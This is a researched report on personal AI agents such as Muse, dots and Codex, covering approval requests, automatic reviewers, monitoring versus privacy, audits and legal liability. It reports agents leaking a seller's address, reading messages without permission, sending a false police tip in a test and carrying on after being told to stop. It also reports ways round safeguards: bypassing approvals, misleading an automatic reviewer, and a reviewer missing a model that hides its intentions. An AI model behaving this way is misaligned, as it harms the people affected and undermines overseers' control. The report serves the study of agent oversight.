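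Unlike approval requests, these safeguards don't require the user's attention, which is their great advantage. But they mainly protect against hijacking and theft. They didn't stop Muse from giving out the keyboard seller's address, because his settings allowed it.

Connectors also limit an agent by determining which accounts it can use. Meta built an initial set with the companies that run the services, but Muse can also write its own connectors for other services that software can control. The list a user sees when setting up Muse may therefore not cover everything Muse can reach a month later.

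OpenAI's dots have a similar design. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026), each dot has its own computer and can access the apps its user chooses to connect. The user sets preferences for what the dot may do in "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before it acts. Dots also look for ways to help between conversations, but this unprompted research is read-only, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

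The read-only limit rules out a whole class of mistakes without asking the user anything. It doesn't protect the user's privacy in the same way, since the dot still reads whatever is in the connected apps. The dot may also read a planted instruction and act on it later, when it has permission to change things.

### What companies have measured

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* includes the heading "You're always in control". Whether that is true depends on how often a dot asks when it should, how often the separate check catches a bad action, and how well users answer. A description of the design can't show any of these. Sheasha is more cautious about Muse, saying it "can and will still make mistakes", but predicts that the safeguards will make them much rarer and less damaging. Meta also offers outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. This should reveal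 weaknesses, but it won't show how often ordinary errands go wrong.

In tests from July 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT Agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that required it. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and changes to who could access a document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

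The company also tried eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since an agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about once in 17 attempts. All these tests measure whether the agent asks the question, so they don't show whether users give the right answer.

### Defaults at work

Employers can set limits that individual users might not bother to set. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) covers agents that teams share in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. By default, a person has to approve any "write" action, meaning one that changes something in a connected system. Administrators decide which apps and actions are available. They can also restrict the details of a request, which should let them, for example, allow email only to addresses inside the company.

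However, the employee who builds an agent can change the approval setting, and this may affect other people. In the messaging app Slack, an agent generally uses a shared connection or one the builder set up, because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. A colleague who makes a request in a Slack channel may therefore trigger an action that uses someone else's access, without knowing whether the agent will ask for approval first.

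Companies also get much more detailed records than most households could use. OpenAI logs each run, each use of a connector and each change to an agent's memory, and 99% of events reach the log within 30 minutes. That is too late to stop an email but may be soon enough to correct a customer record. Builders can restore an earlier version of an agent to fix its instructions, but this doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. OpenAI leaves that to its customers, and advises administrators to decide, before they introduce an agent widely, how they will review, approve and roll back its actions.

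### Apple's restrictions on the Mac

An operating system can limit an agent without relying on the agent's developer. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced new controls for the Mac because agents could reach mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Grantham-Philips reports that the announcement followed a dispute about Meta's Muse. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, had written that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, without specific permission. Meta's spokesperson replied that users had to turn on both a Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that opens most of the computer's files to an app. Aten said he had turned on neither.

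Apple planned to allow Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action", according to Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*, reports that the new version has stronger warnings before a user grants this access and includes permissions for individual apps. With these permissions, a user could let an agent read their calendar but not their messages.

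App-by-app permission is the more important of the two changes, because it lets users give an agent access to some apps without giving it access to all of them. People can still click through a stronger warning, though they will see it so rarely that they may well read it. The warning also doesn't cover screenshots or accessibility tools, which Muse used to reach Signal messages in Reuters' tests, because those need separate permissions.

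### How people respond to frequent requests

OpenAI's own programmers found ways around approval requests. In its default mode, the company's Codex agent works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands on the same computer. Anything else has to wait for the user, even a harmless attempt to open Google's home page. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe three ways in which users respond to the interruptions:

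- They switch to "Full Access" mode, which removes the sandbox and the requests.
- They write standing permissions that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write in that language.
- They approve commands without fully understanding them, through tiredness, lack of expertise or both.

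One person had even given standing approval to a command that starts another copy of Codex with the safety checks turned off. These people work at an AI company, so they should understand the risks better than most users of a personal agent. Trębacz and colleagues don't give a number for any of the three responses, and they were introducing a product meant to replace the requests. Their account is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

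Programmers also have an advantage over people who use agents for errands, because their approval requests show the exact command. A user who sees "Allow Muse to manage your Marketplace listings?" has to guess what that includes and may guess wrong, as the keyboard seller did.

### What 200 requests a day would catch

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 200 actions a day and asks its user to approve each one. One action in 500 is harmful, and the user catches half of those. The agent then attempts 0.4 harmful actions a day (200 ÷ 500), and 0.2 get through, or one every five days on average. If she spends 15 seconds on each request, she spends 50 minutes a day on approvals.

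Now suppose 20 of the 200 actions are irreversible or outward-facing, such as making a payment, permanently deleting a file or sending an email, and these 20 include half of the harmful actions. The agent could ask for approval only for these 20.

| What the agent asks about | Requests a day | Harmful requests she catches | Harmful irreversible or outward-facing actions that get through | Other harmful actions that get through |
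|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, and she approves it all unread | 200 | 0% | One every 5 days | One every 5 days |
| Everything | 200 | 50% | One every 10 days | One every 10 days |
| Only the 20 | 20 | 50% | One every 10 days | One every 5 days |
| Only the 20, and she reads them more carefully | 20 | 80% | One every 25 days | One every 5 days |

Asking her about only the 20 removes nine-tenths of the requests without letting through any more of the mistakes that are hardest to repair. She could spend a full minute on each request, four times as long as before, and still save half an hour a day. If the extra time raises her catch rate to 80%, which is plausible but a guess, fewer than half as many serious mistakes will get through. If her catch rate stays the same, she saves time but is no safer.

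In exchange, twice as many of the other harmful actions get through. These might include filing a document in the wrong folder or archiving an email she still needs. She can fix them if she has a log and an undo function and checks the log before they cause further trouble.

The software also has to sort the actions correctly. Adding a guest to a calendar entry looks like a private edit, but it may send an invitation. If the agent treated one in ten of the harmful outward-facing or irreversible actions as routine, one such action would get through about every 18 days, compared with every 25 days with perfect sorting.

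### Letting another model approve

Software can also answer most of the requests. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a second agent decides whether an action may go beyond the sandbox, based on what the user asked for, the security rules and the likely damage. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has clearly authorised, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. The reviewer has no task to finish, so it isn't under the same pressure as the working agent to treat a restriction as an obstacle.

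Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved real requests to go beyond the sandbox | 99.1% |
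| Refused invented cases of overeager behaviour, such as weakening security or deleting data | 90.3% |
| Refused invented prompt injections involving stolen data or hostile code | 99.3% |
| Refused invented prompt injections of every type, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |

The approval figure comes from requests that users had approved, so it shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what people allow, but not whether either of them was right. The refusal figures are more useful. If a reviewer caught 90% of the serious harmful actions in the insurance customer's example, one would get through about every 50 days. That is half as many as when she reads requests carefully, and it would take almost none of her time.

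That comparison probably makes the software look better than it is. The test cases were artificial and came from programming, and the researchers don't report how many of them people would have caught. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it offers no guarantee. It sees only the actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so it could miss a model that hides its intentions or does damage inside the sandbox. For a personal agent, the hardest judgements are also less technical. A reviewer can recognise a stolen password more easily than it can tell whether a user would mind telling a buyer where he lives.

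Even so, an automatic reviewer is likely to handle routine requests better than a tired person. The user's attention is more useful for questions that only she can answer, such as whether she wants to spend the money.

### Fatigue or justified trust?

By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI, and its share was growing. People who hand over approval may have learned from the agent's work that they can trust it with the task. If about 99 requests in 100 should be approved, reading all of them is a poor use of time. Managers check a new employee's work less closely after a few good months for much the same reason.

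This may be true of many users, but the growth of automatic approval can't establish it, because tired users would make the same choice. The measure also counts text rather than users. Auto-review allows long unattended runs that process a lot of text, so its share could rise even if no more users chose it.

A run of good results is weak evidence that an agent won't cause rare harm. If one action in 500 is harmful, there is a 67% chance of no harm in 200 actions (0.998²⁰⁰). If one in 10,000 is disastrous, there is a 90% chance of no disaster in 1,000 actions. The user may also not notice harm when it happens. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the people whose weaker agents got them worse deals didn't seem to realise it.

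A company could test the two explanations by mixing a few harmless but clearly wrong requests in with the real ones, such as a payment to the wrong shop that would never go through. If experienced users have good reason for their trust, they should still refuse these requests, and they should mostly hand over actions they can reverse. If they are tired, they should refuse fewer of them as the day's requests pile up. With one planted request per person, about 40 people in each group would usually be enough to tell a refusal rate of 50% from one of 80%.

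The company would learn nothing from the planted requests about users who have turned off all approval requests. For those users, it would need someone other than the user to check a random sample of completed actions, and compare the rate of harm with the rate in similar tasks where a person approved each step.

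## Can developers and auditors oversee agents that differ for every user?

Developers and auditors can only partly oversee agents that differ for every user. A company can test its agent before release, but it can't try every combination of accounts, permissions and memories that users will give the agent. It can also monitor the agent in use, but then either its staff or its software has to read users' private data. Outsiders see little of this testing and monitoring unless the company publishes it.

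### What testing before release covers

A chatbot's answer depends mostly on the model and the conversation, so testers can get a fair idea of how it will behave by sending it enough questions. An agent's next action also depends on its tools, its user's permissions, what its memory retrieves, and the websites and emails it reads. Muse gave out the keyboard seller's address because of his stored profile, his permissions and a buyer's request, and a test of the model alone would have included none of these.

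For this reason, Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about a model may give regulators and buyers false assurance about the agents built on it. Often nobody can see the whole system. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its Breeze business agents, and the companies that set them up can't inspect the underlying model. After release, Muse also "builds its own tools, and edits itself", Sheasha writes, so a user's Muse may soon contain software that nobody at Meta has tested.

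The number of possible set-ups grows very quickly with the number of connectors. Suppose an agent has 20 connectors, and the user can set each one to "off", "read only" or "read and change". That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, set-ups. Testing each of them once would take about 110 years at one test a second.

Testers don't need to try every configuration, because many faults require a combination of only two settings, such as read access to a mailbox and permission to post on a marketplace. The 20 connectors form 190 pairs, each with nine possible combinations of settings. That makes 1,710 combinations, and each test covers 190 of them. A few dozen well-chosen tests can therefore cover them all, though they could still miss faults that require a combination of four or five settings.

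Memory and web pages are harder to cover because there is no list of settings to work through. Testers can invent synthetic users with mail, calendars and past conversations. They know every private fact about these users, so they can easily spot a leak, and they can repeat the same test on each new version without harming anyone. But synthetic users only get into situations that somebody thought of, so these tests would probably miss an unforeseen problem like the late-night keyboard collection.

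Testing copies of real users' agents, if the users agreed, would reveal more unexpected behaviour but still provide little evidence about rare failures. If a company tested 3,000 randomly chosen agents and found no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 of 10 million users. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The results would also go out of date as users connected new accounts and the agents saved new memories.

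Realistic tests can be dangerous too. In its July test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests after the models acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These limits protect outsiders, but they also make the internet access in the test less like what a released agent will have.

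### Privacy against monitoring

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) divides oversight into auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If audits cover less, monitoring and investigation have to do more. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

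Monitoring and investigation both need records. A provider that can read all of them can notice a fraud spread over many conversations, or an agent that began misfiling tax letters after its last update. But a curious employee, a hacker or a court order could expose the same records. Users are protected from all three if the provider can't read any records, but it then misses both problems. If Meta couldn't read Muse's records, it would have to ask the employee who received unexplained bank balances to share his records.

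In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep sessions with its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse. Some business customers were angry because they didn't want an AI company to hold their confidential data, Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Ukrainian for "OpenAI seeks to outdo Anthropic with new customer privacy protections").

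*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling for personal agents to have "a fully private mode" that would shut out Meta and every other provider. Meta's Muse doesn't have one yet, and Meta may train its models on what people do with Muse unless they turn this off.

### Alerts without the content

One attempted solution is to have software read the records and pass on only totals or alerts. The study of Codex users worked with totals, which can show that a kind of failure is becoming more common but not what went wrong in a particular case. Totals also miss any failure the classifier doesn't recognise.

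OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses alerts. The company describes it in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August. It is for businesses that use OpenAI's models through the API under an agreement that OpenAI won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately, so they can miss misuse spread over several. They can also miss an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. The new system works as follows:

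1. The customer keeps the records on its own computers. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.
2. Software looks for signs of risk across related interactions.
3. If it finds any, OpenAI receives the type of risk and its severity, but none of the content. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant records.

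The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them and the company can report them as the law requires. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of the rollout to 22 September. The system doesn't cover people who use a dot through a ChatGPT subscription.

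An alert is hard to judge without seeing the content that triggered it. Suppose customers run a million tasks a day, ten of them seriously harmful. Software that catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI cannot read the flagged tasks to sort them, so it has to act on the alert, ignore it or ask the customer. Looking at several interactions together should reduce the false alerts, but OpenAI's announcement includes no error rates.

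The customer therefore does most of the investigating. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He also points out that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time. OpenAI's arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee. It is less suitable when the customer itself is misusing the agent, because that customer also holds the evidence.

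### Encrypted machines

Another approach is to process the data where even the provider can't read it. When Meta launched its Muse agent, it promised a "Muse Confidential VM" that would encrypt the user's whole virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds (Meta, 2026). Meta hoped to release it before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

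Meta already uses this approach, called confidential computing, for AI features in WhatsApp such as message summaries. The processor runs the software in a protected area that the rest of the data centre can't read, and produces a signed checksum of that software. The user's phone then checks whether the checksum is listed in a ledger kept by a third party, which is called attestation (Meta, 2025). If it is, the phone sends the messages, encrypted with a temporary key that Meta doesn't have.

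Each step can go wrong. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Two are described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026):

- The system loaded some settings after computing the checksum. A malicious Meta employee could have used them to add code that recorded every message, and the checksum would still have matched.
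- The signed checksum had no date or other proof that it was new. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could have copied its checksum and keys, then used them indefinitely to impersonate it.

Meta fixed both. In total, it resolved 16 of the problems, partly resolved four and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the basic approach is sound but depends on getting hundreds of details right.

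Muse would be harder to protect than message summaries because it stores data for months, and anything it sends to a shop leaves the protected machine. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reports that the AI model, and sometimes the browser, runs outside the user's virtual machine. Encrypting only that machine would leave the data readable whenever the model used it, so Meta would have to protect the model's computers too. Meta didn't explain in the announcement how it would do this.

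Muse's safety classifiers already run on the user's virtual machine, separately from the agent, so they could still monitor the agent and block its actions if that machine were encrypted. But Meta wouldn't find out what the classifiers had missed unless users reported it.

The same hardware might also help auditors. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that they may not have to choose between privacy and verification. A checksum could prove to an auditor that every user's machine was running an agreed monitor, without revealing anyone's data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, also argues that privacy and safety can improve together, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are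 difficult because each one changes the checksum, so someone has to approve the new version. A careless approval could let in a monitor that reveals more data or catches fewer problems.

| Approach | What the provider sees | What it may miss | Whom users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable records, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage | Whole sessions | Anything it doesn't search for | The provider's staff, security and promises |
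| Alerts only, such as Private Safety Processing | The type and severity of a risk | Whether the alert is correct | OpenAI's software, and the business that holds the records |
| Encrypted machines, such as Meta's planned version of Muse | Nothing inside the machine, if the design works | Whatever the checks inside fail to block | The chip makers, Meta's software, and whoever inspects it |

In the last case, the user also relies on an app written by Meta to check the checksum. Outside researchers can inspect the protected software only if they can rebuild it and get the same checksum. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on this but that it remained difficult.

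### What the AI Agent Index found

Most developers publish little about how they test their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents chosen from 95 candidates. It records 45 kinds of information about each agent, including eight about safety, based on what was public at the end of 2025. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were empty.

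| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. The researchers found documented testing by outsiders only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than its underlying model. Developers had published task performance scores for nine agents, often without any safety scores. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

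A company with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, mainly in English and Mandarin, and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The 2024 edition used different criteria, so comparing the two can't show whether companies have become more open. The 2025 edition predates Grok Bot, Muse and dots.

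### Incidents that come to light late

An incident gets reported only if someone notices it, realises that an agent caused it and knows whom to tell. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test, Anthropic was running the test and could read everything Claude did, yet the police heard about it only after nearly twelve weeks. An error by a household's agent could easily take longer to surface, because its user may not check and the recipient of a strange email may not know that software wrote it. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of telling users or other people by default that they are dealing with an AI. An identifier linking each agent to its operator would at least show the recipient whom to contact.

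Companies also find problems that the public learns about from journalists. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) revealed in October that Muse had contained a flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta fixed it before launch, so the testing worked. But outsiders judging how well Meta isolates each user's machine would have wanted to know about the flaw on launch day.

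In October 2026, the American government's AI task force told companies to report incidents in which models misbehave, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. These reports will be comparable only if companies agree on what to count. One company might count every email sent without permission, while another counts only break-ins.

### The auditors due by 31 December

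On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they will form internal safety teams by the same date. They will also announce a process for internal controls meant to keep models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

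These commitments are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will also choose the auditors, which could discourage harsh findings. The audits could still be useful. Trail of Bits found serious faults in a system that Meta was about to launch, and published them along with Meta's fixes and Meta's reasons for leaving some problems alone.

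The wording could matter more, because an auditor who examined only "model safety" might never see the permissions, connectors and memories that determine what a personal agent does. To audit Muse or dots properly, the auditor would need to examine complete agents, including some that had been in use for months.

### What outsiders can find out

Researchers can learn a lot from ordinary accounts. Jarin and colleagues used them to show that some products disclose personal details after deletion, and Reuters reproduced Muse's access to Signal messages. XenoSpectrum discusses measurements from inside one user's Muse machine, which had two virtual processors, about 8 GB of memory and 100 GB of storage. It cautions that these figures describe one working environment and may not apply to every user.

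Such tests can prove that something happens, but not how often it happens to other people. To find that out, outsiders would need four things from providers:

- **Test accounts** that behave like ordinary ones, with permission to attack them and notice of any change to the model or its safeguards. Without that notice, a researcher who gets a different result a week later can't tell why.
- **Logs** that record the model version, the permissions in force, the memories retrieved and every tool call. Users could choose to donate these, as Dash and colleagues' participants donated their ChatGPT histories.
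- **Incident counts** that use a shared definition and include the time from each event to its detection.
- **Totals of use** for each kind of task, such as the number of payments or emails.

The number of errors an agent makes and the total number of actions it takes are useful only together. Forty payments to the wrong recipient would be one error in 50,000 if the agent had made two million payments, but one in 100 if it had made 4,000, and few people would trust an agent with their bank account at that rate. Neither number would reveal anything about an individual user, so a provider could publish both without compromising its users' privacy.

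## Who is responsible when an agent acts for someone?

A contract that an agent makes usually binds its user, because the law treats the agent as the user's tool. Who pays for other harm depends mainly on who was at fault. In California, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI acted on its own. People whose data an agent gives away may have claims against the companies involved, but they may not find out that it happened.

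### A bad contract and a friend's benefits

A user tells her agent to lower her broadband bill. The agent accepts a two-year contract at £38 a month from a company that sells the same service for £28, a mistake that will cost her £240. While asking the company for a discount, the agent also mentions that a friend who is staying with her receives a disability benefit, information it got from his messages.

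The table gives the likely answers in Britain, the EU and most of the United States, though courts have decided very few cases about agents.

| | Bound by the contract? | Bears the £240? | Answers to the friend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Probably | Yes, unless she can cancel or shift the loss | Probably not under data protection law |
| Agent's provider | No | Only if she can prove a legal claim and its terms allow one | Probably, at least for data it uses for its own purposes |
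| Broadband company | Yes, as the other party | Only if it misled her or took advantage of an obvious mistake | Yes, for what it records |
| Employer | Only if the agent was buying for the business | Yes, if the contract binds it | Yes, if the agent was working for the business |

### Why the agent's "yes" counts as the user's

Unlike a human agent, such as a lawyer who signs for a client, software cannot owe duties, be sued or pay damages, so the law has to attribute its acts to someone else. Tang and Saadé find that the existing law of agency, contracts and product liability gives only partial guidance on how to do so.

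In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires the agent's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Lawmakers were thinking of ordering systems that followed fixed rules, so courts may still have to decide whether a language model's unexpected choice counts as the user's act.

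English law has no equivalent statute, and the outcome generally depends on how things would reasonably look to the other party. The agent accepted from the user's own account, so the company could reasonably think she had agreed. A private instruction to the agent to stay under £30 wouldn't help her, because the company couldn't have known about it. She would have a better case if the price was an obvious mistake, such as £3,800 a month.

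Her best protection is probably ordinary consumer law. In Britain and the EU, people can cancel most contracts they make online within 14 days without giving a reason, but she has to notice the contract in time. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, half of which took 70 days or more to come to light. Most of those were not shopping errors, but a similar delay would make her miss the deadline to cancel.

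If she was buying broadband for her office, with or without an agent, the contract would bind her employer, provided the employer had authorised her to buy such things or had led the supplier to think so.

### Who pays for the mistake?

Such losses already happen. Vogel describes an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

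The best-known ruling on who pays is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly suggested to him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

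The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Re*) and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The same reasoning would help the user if the broadband company's own chatbot had told her agent that £38 was the lowest price.

*Moffatt* doesn't show what happens when the customer's software makes the mistake. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay for giving careless information, so it didn't need to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The ruling also carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially.

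California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. This applies to users as well as companies, so if the friend sued the user, the user couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own.

AB 316 removes one defence, but the person suing still has to prove their case. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the user had clicked "always allow" for contracts, for example, the provider would surely raise it. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and the provider's terms may limit what the user can claim.

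New EU rules on product liability, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. They apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't cover a bad deal made by an agent.

Her bank may not refund her either. American law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised payments, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that this limit may not cover payments made by agents. If a customer gives her card to another person, the bank can generally treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank to stop. It is unclear whether software counts as another person, but if it is only her tool, the payment is her own and the limit still doesn't protect her.

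### Who answers to the friend?

The agent has passed on the friend's information outside the setting in which he shared it. The GDPR, which Britain has kept in its own version, puts most duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, who counts as the controller depends on who actually makes these decisions, whatever the contract says.

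The GDPR exempts people who use data for purely personal or household purposes, so a user may not count as the controller even though she chose the agent's task. Under the regulation's preamble, the exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means of processing the data.

A provider that trains its models on the friend's messages is a controller for that training. It may also be a controller for the errand if it decides what the agent records about other people. Meta's instructions for Muse to keep a page on each person in a user's life would be strong evidence that Meta decides this. Muse launched only in the United States, but OpenAI brought dots to Britain and the European Economic Area in December.

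In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also warns against defining purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. A purpose like "helping the user" would justify reading almost anything, including a friend's messages that an agent wouldn't need for a narrower purpose like "comparing broadband prices".

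Consent has to be specific and informed, and come from the person the data is about, so a user who clicks "allow" for her messages can't consent for everyone who has written to her. Companies can use some data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person. But receiving a disability benefit reveals something about a person's health, and using health data requires a further justification, often explicit consent. Revealing it to get somebody else a discount would be hard to justify.

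The friend has the right to learn who holds his data, to get a copy, and in many cases to object or have it erased. The broadband company could probably find his name in its notes. The agent's provider might have to search another person's private account, and it can withhold material if disclosing it would harm her rights. If he suffered harm, he could claim full compensation from any controller that shares responsibility for it, and the companies would have to split the cost among themselves.

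Darous, writing for the French regulator CNIL, sees a real risk that people will lose control of their data because they can't follow where agents send it. Agents that work across several companies' services also make it harder to tell which company is responsible for what. European law already applies to agents, but Darous thinks regulators will have to adapt how they apply it.

### Is the user's permission enough to enter a website?

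The broadband company might not want agents on its website at all. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account, and Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that it had repeatedly refused to make the agent identify itself. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that would have barred the agent from its site while the case continued, but judges put the injunction on hold while Perplexity appealed.

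Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. To win, Amazon also had to show that Perplexity obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that the customer accesses Amazon, with the agent's help. The reasoning depends on how Comet works:

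1. The customer's own computer requests pages from Amazon.
2. The agent takes screenshots on that computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for what to do next, without ever contacting Amazon's servers.

Amazon replied that Perplexity should be responsible for the agent's actions because its servers direct the agent. The court disagreed because the law covers access by a person, and the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers just by sending instructions to the tool. The court also reads ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's reading might have made ordinary customers guilty of helping with a crime.

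EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision because, in its view, large companies often use this law to bully smaller ones that make helpful tools. Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the company argues that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms for letting them in. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

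The ruling may not protect newer agents such as Grok Bot, Muse and dots, which all work from computers in the cloud. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) concludes that agents carry more legal risk if they don't go through the customer's computer. It would be odd if the same task, done on the same customer's instructions, counted as hacking because the browser was in a data centre. The court's concern about criminalising ordinary customers would apply to these agents too, but the court expressly left such cases open.

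It also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse and telling customers that unauthorised agents break its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep others out.

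The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal because the court limited its ruling to the facts it had been given.

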